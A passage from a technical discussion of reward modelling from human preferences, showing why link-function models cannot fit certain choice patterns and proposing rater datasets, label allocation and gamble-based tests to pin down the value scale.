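Yamasaki's model, Kallus's methods and Sign-SZPO allow many link functions, but all assume that choices depend on a difference between scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that modelling choices through a link function rules out cycles. Such a model also rules out the choices between holidays in Paris and Rome, though a flexible link function can hide this if there are too few options.

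For instance, Paris could score 0, Rome 1, and Paris plus a dollar 3. A curve that stays at 50% up to a gap of 1, reaches 51% at a gap of 2 and jumps to 99% at a gap of 3 reproduces all three win rates exactly. Rome then scores well above Paris, although the person likes them equally.

Adding Rome plus a dollar as an option exposes the error. Paris plus a dollar beats Paris 99% of the time, but Rome plus a dollar beats Paris only 51% of the time, so Paris plus a dollar must have a higher score than Rome plus a dollar. The same reasoning with Rome as the opponent implies the reverse. Both can't be true, so no rising curve fits, even one with flat stretches.

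These methods also cannot determine whether the value is the score or its exponential. Kallus's KL budget makes only the unit of the scores irrelevant, so deciding between the two requires a different kind of data.

### Collecting more informative comparisons

Developers could collect a small dataset to study the choice rule, in addition to the large one they use for training. If 20 raters each judged every pair among four answers to each of 100 prompts twice, in separate sessions, they would produce 24,000 judgments, slightly fewer than Whitfill and Slocum collected from five raters.

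Asking each rater the same question twice separates inconsistency within raters from disagreement between them. Suppose 75% of judgments favour one answer. If every rater chooses it three times in four, a rater's two judgments will match 62.5% of the time. If three quarters of the raters always choose it and the rest never do, each rater's two judgments will always match. The dataset should therefore identify the rater behind each judgment. It should also record which answer appeared first, since a preference for one position can distort the curve.

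For half of the prompts, the researchers could use four answers that rise steadily in quality. They could then test whether log-odds add up within each set of three answers, and compare several sets to see whether one curve can fit them all. For the other half, they could use two very different answers and a slightly improved copy of each. This repeats the test with Paris, Rome and the extra dollar, and can reveal judgments that no choice of curve would fit.

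The best way to divide labels between pairs depends on what is being estimated. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule that gives more labels to pairs whose outcomes are uncertain and pairs that strongly affect the final estimate. For average win rates, a pair near 50% should receive about 2.3 times as many labels as an equally costly pair near 95%. For Bradley–Terry scores, this ratio is reversed, because a small error in a win rate near 95% causes a large error in log-odds. In the paper's simulations, the rule reduced average squared error by only 8% for win rates and 4% for Bradley–Terry scores compared with random selection, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped. Covering every pair is probably more important than finding the ideal allocation.

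To settle the value scale, researchers also need raters to judge how strongly they prefer one answer to another. For example, three answers might have fitted scores of 0, 1.386 and 2.197. If the exponential of the score is the value, the answers are worth 1, 4 and 9, and the improvement from the middle answer to the best (5) is larger than the improvement from the worst to the middle (3). If the score itself is the value, the improvement from the worst to the middle is larger (1.386 against 0.811). Researchers can ask raters which improvement is larger, although raters might compare the improvements as ratios instead of differences.

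Gambles provide a check that doesn't rely on the word "larger". Raters could choose between an assistant that always gives the middle answer and one that gives the best answer with probability q and the worst answer otherwise. Researchers would vary q until raters were indifferent. Raters who maximise the average of the exponential of the score would be indifferent at q = 37.5%, because 9 × 0.375 + 1 × 0.625 = 4. Raters who maximise the average score would be indifferent at about 63%. These predictions are far enough apart that a moderate number of choices could distinguish them.

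An indifference point of 63% could also mean that the answers are worth 1, 4 and 9 but raters dislike risk. A developer training a policy may not need to separate these explanations. A policy is a gamble over answers, so the developer needs a scale whose averages rank such gambles the way people do. However, the raters would have to consider the gamble as it will occur in use, because someone might accept an occasional bad answer across thousands of everyday questions but refuse the same odds for one medical question.
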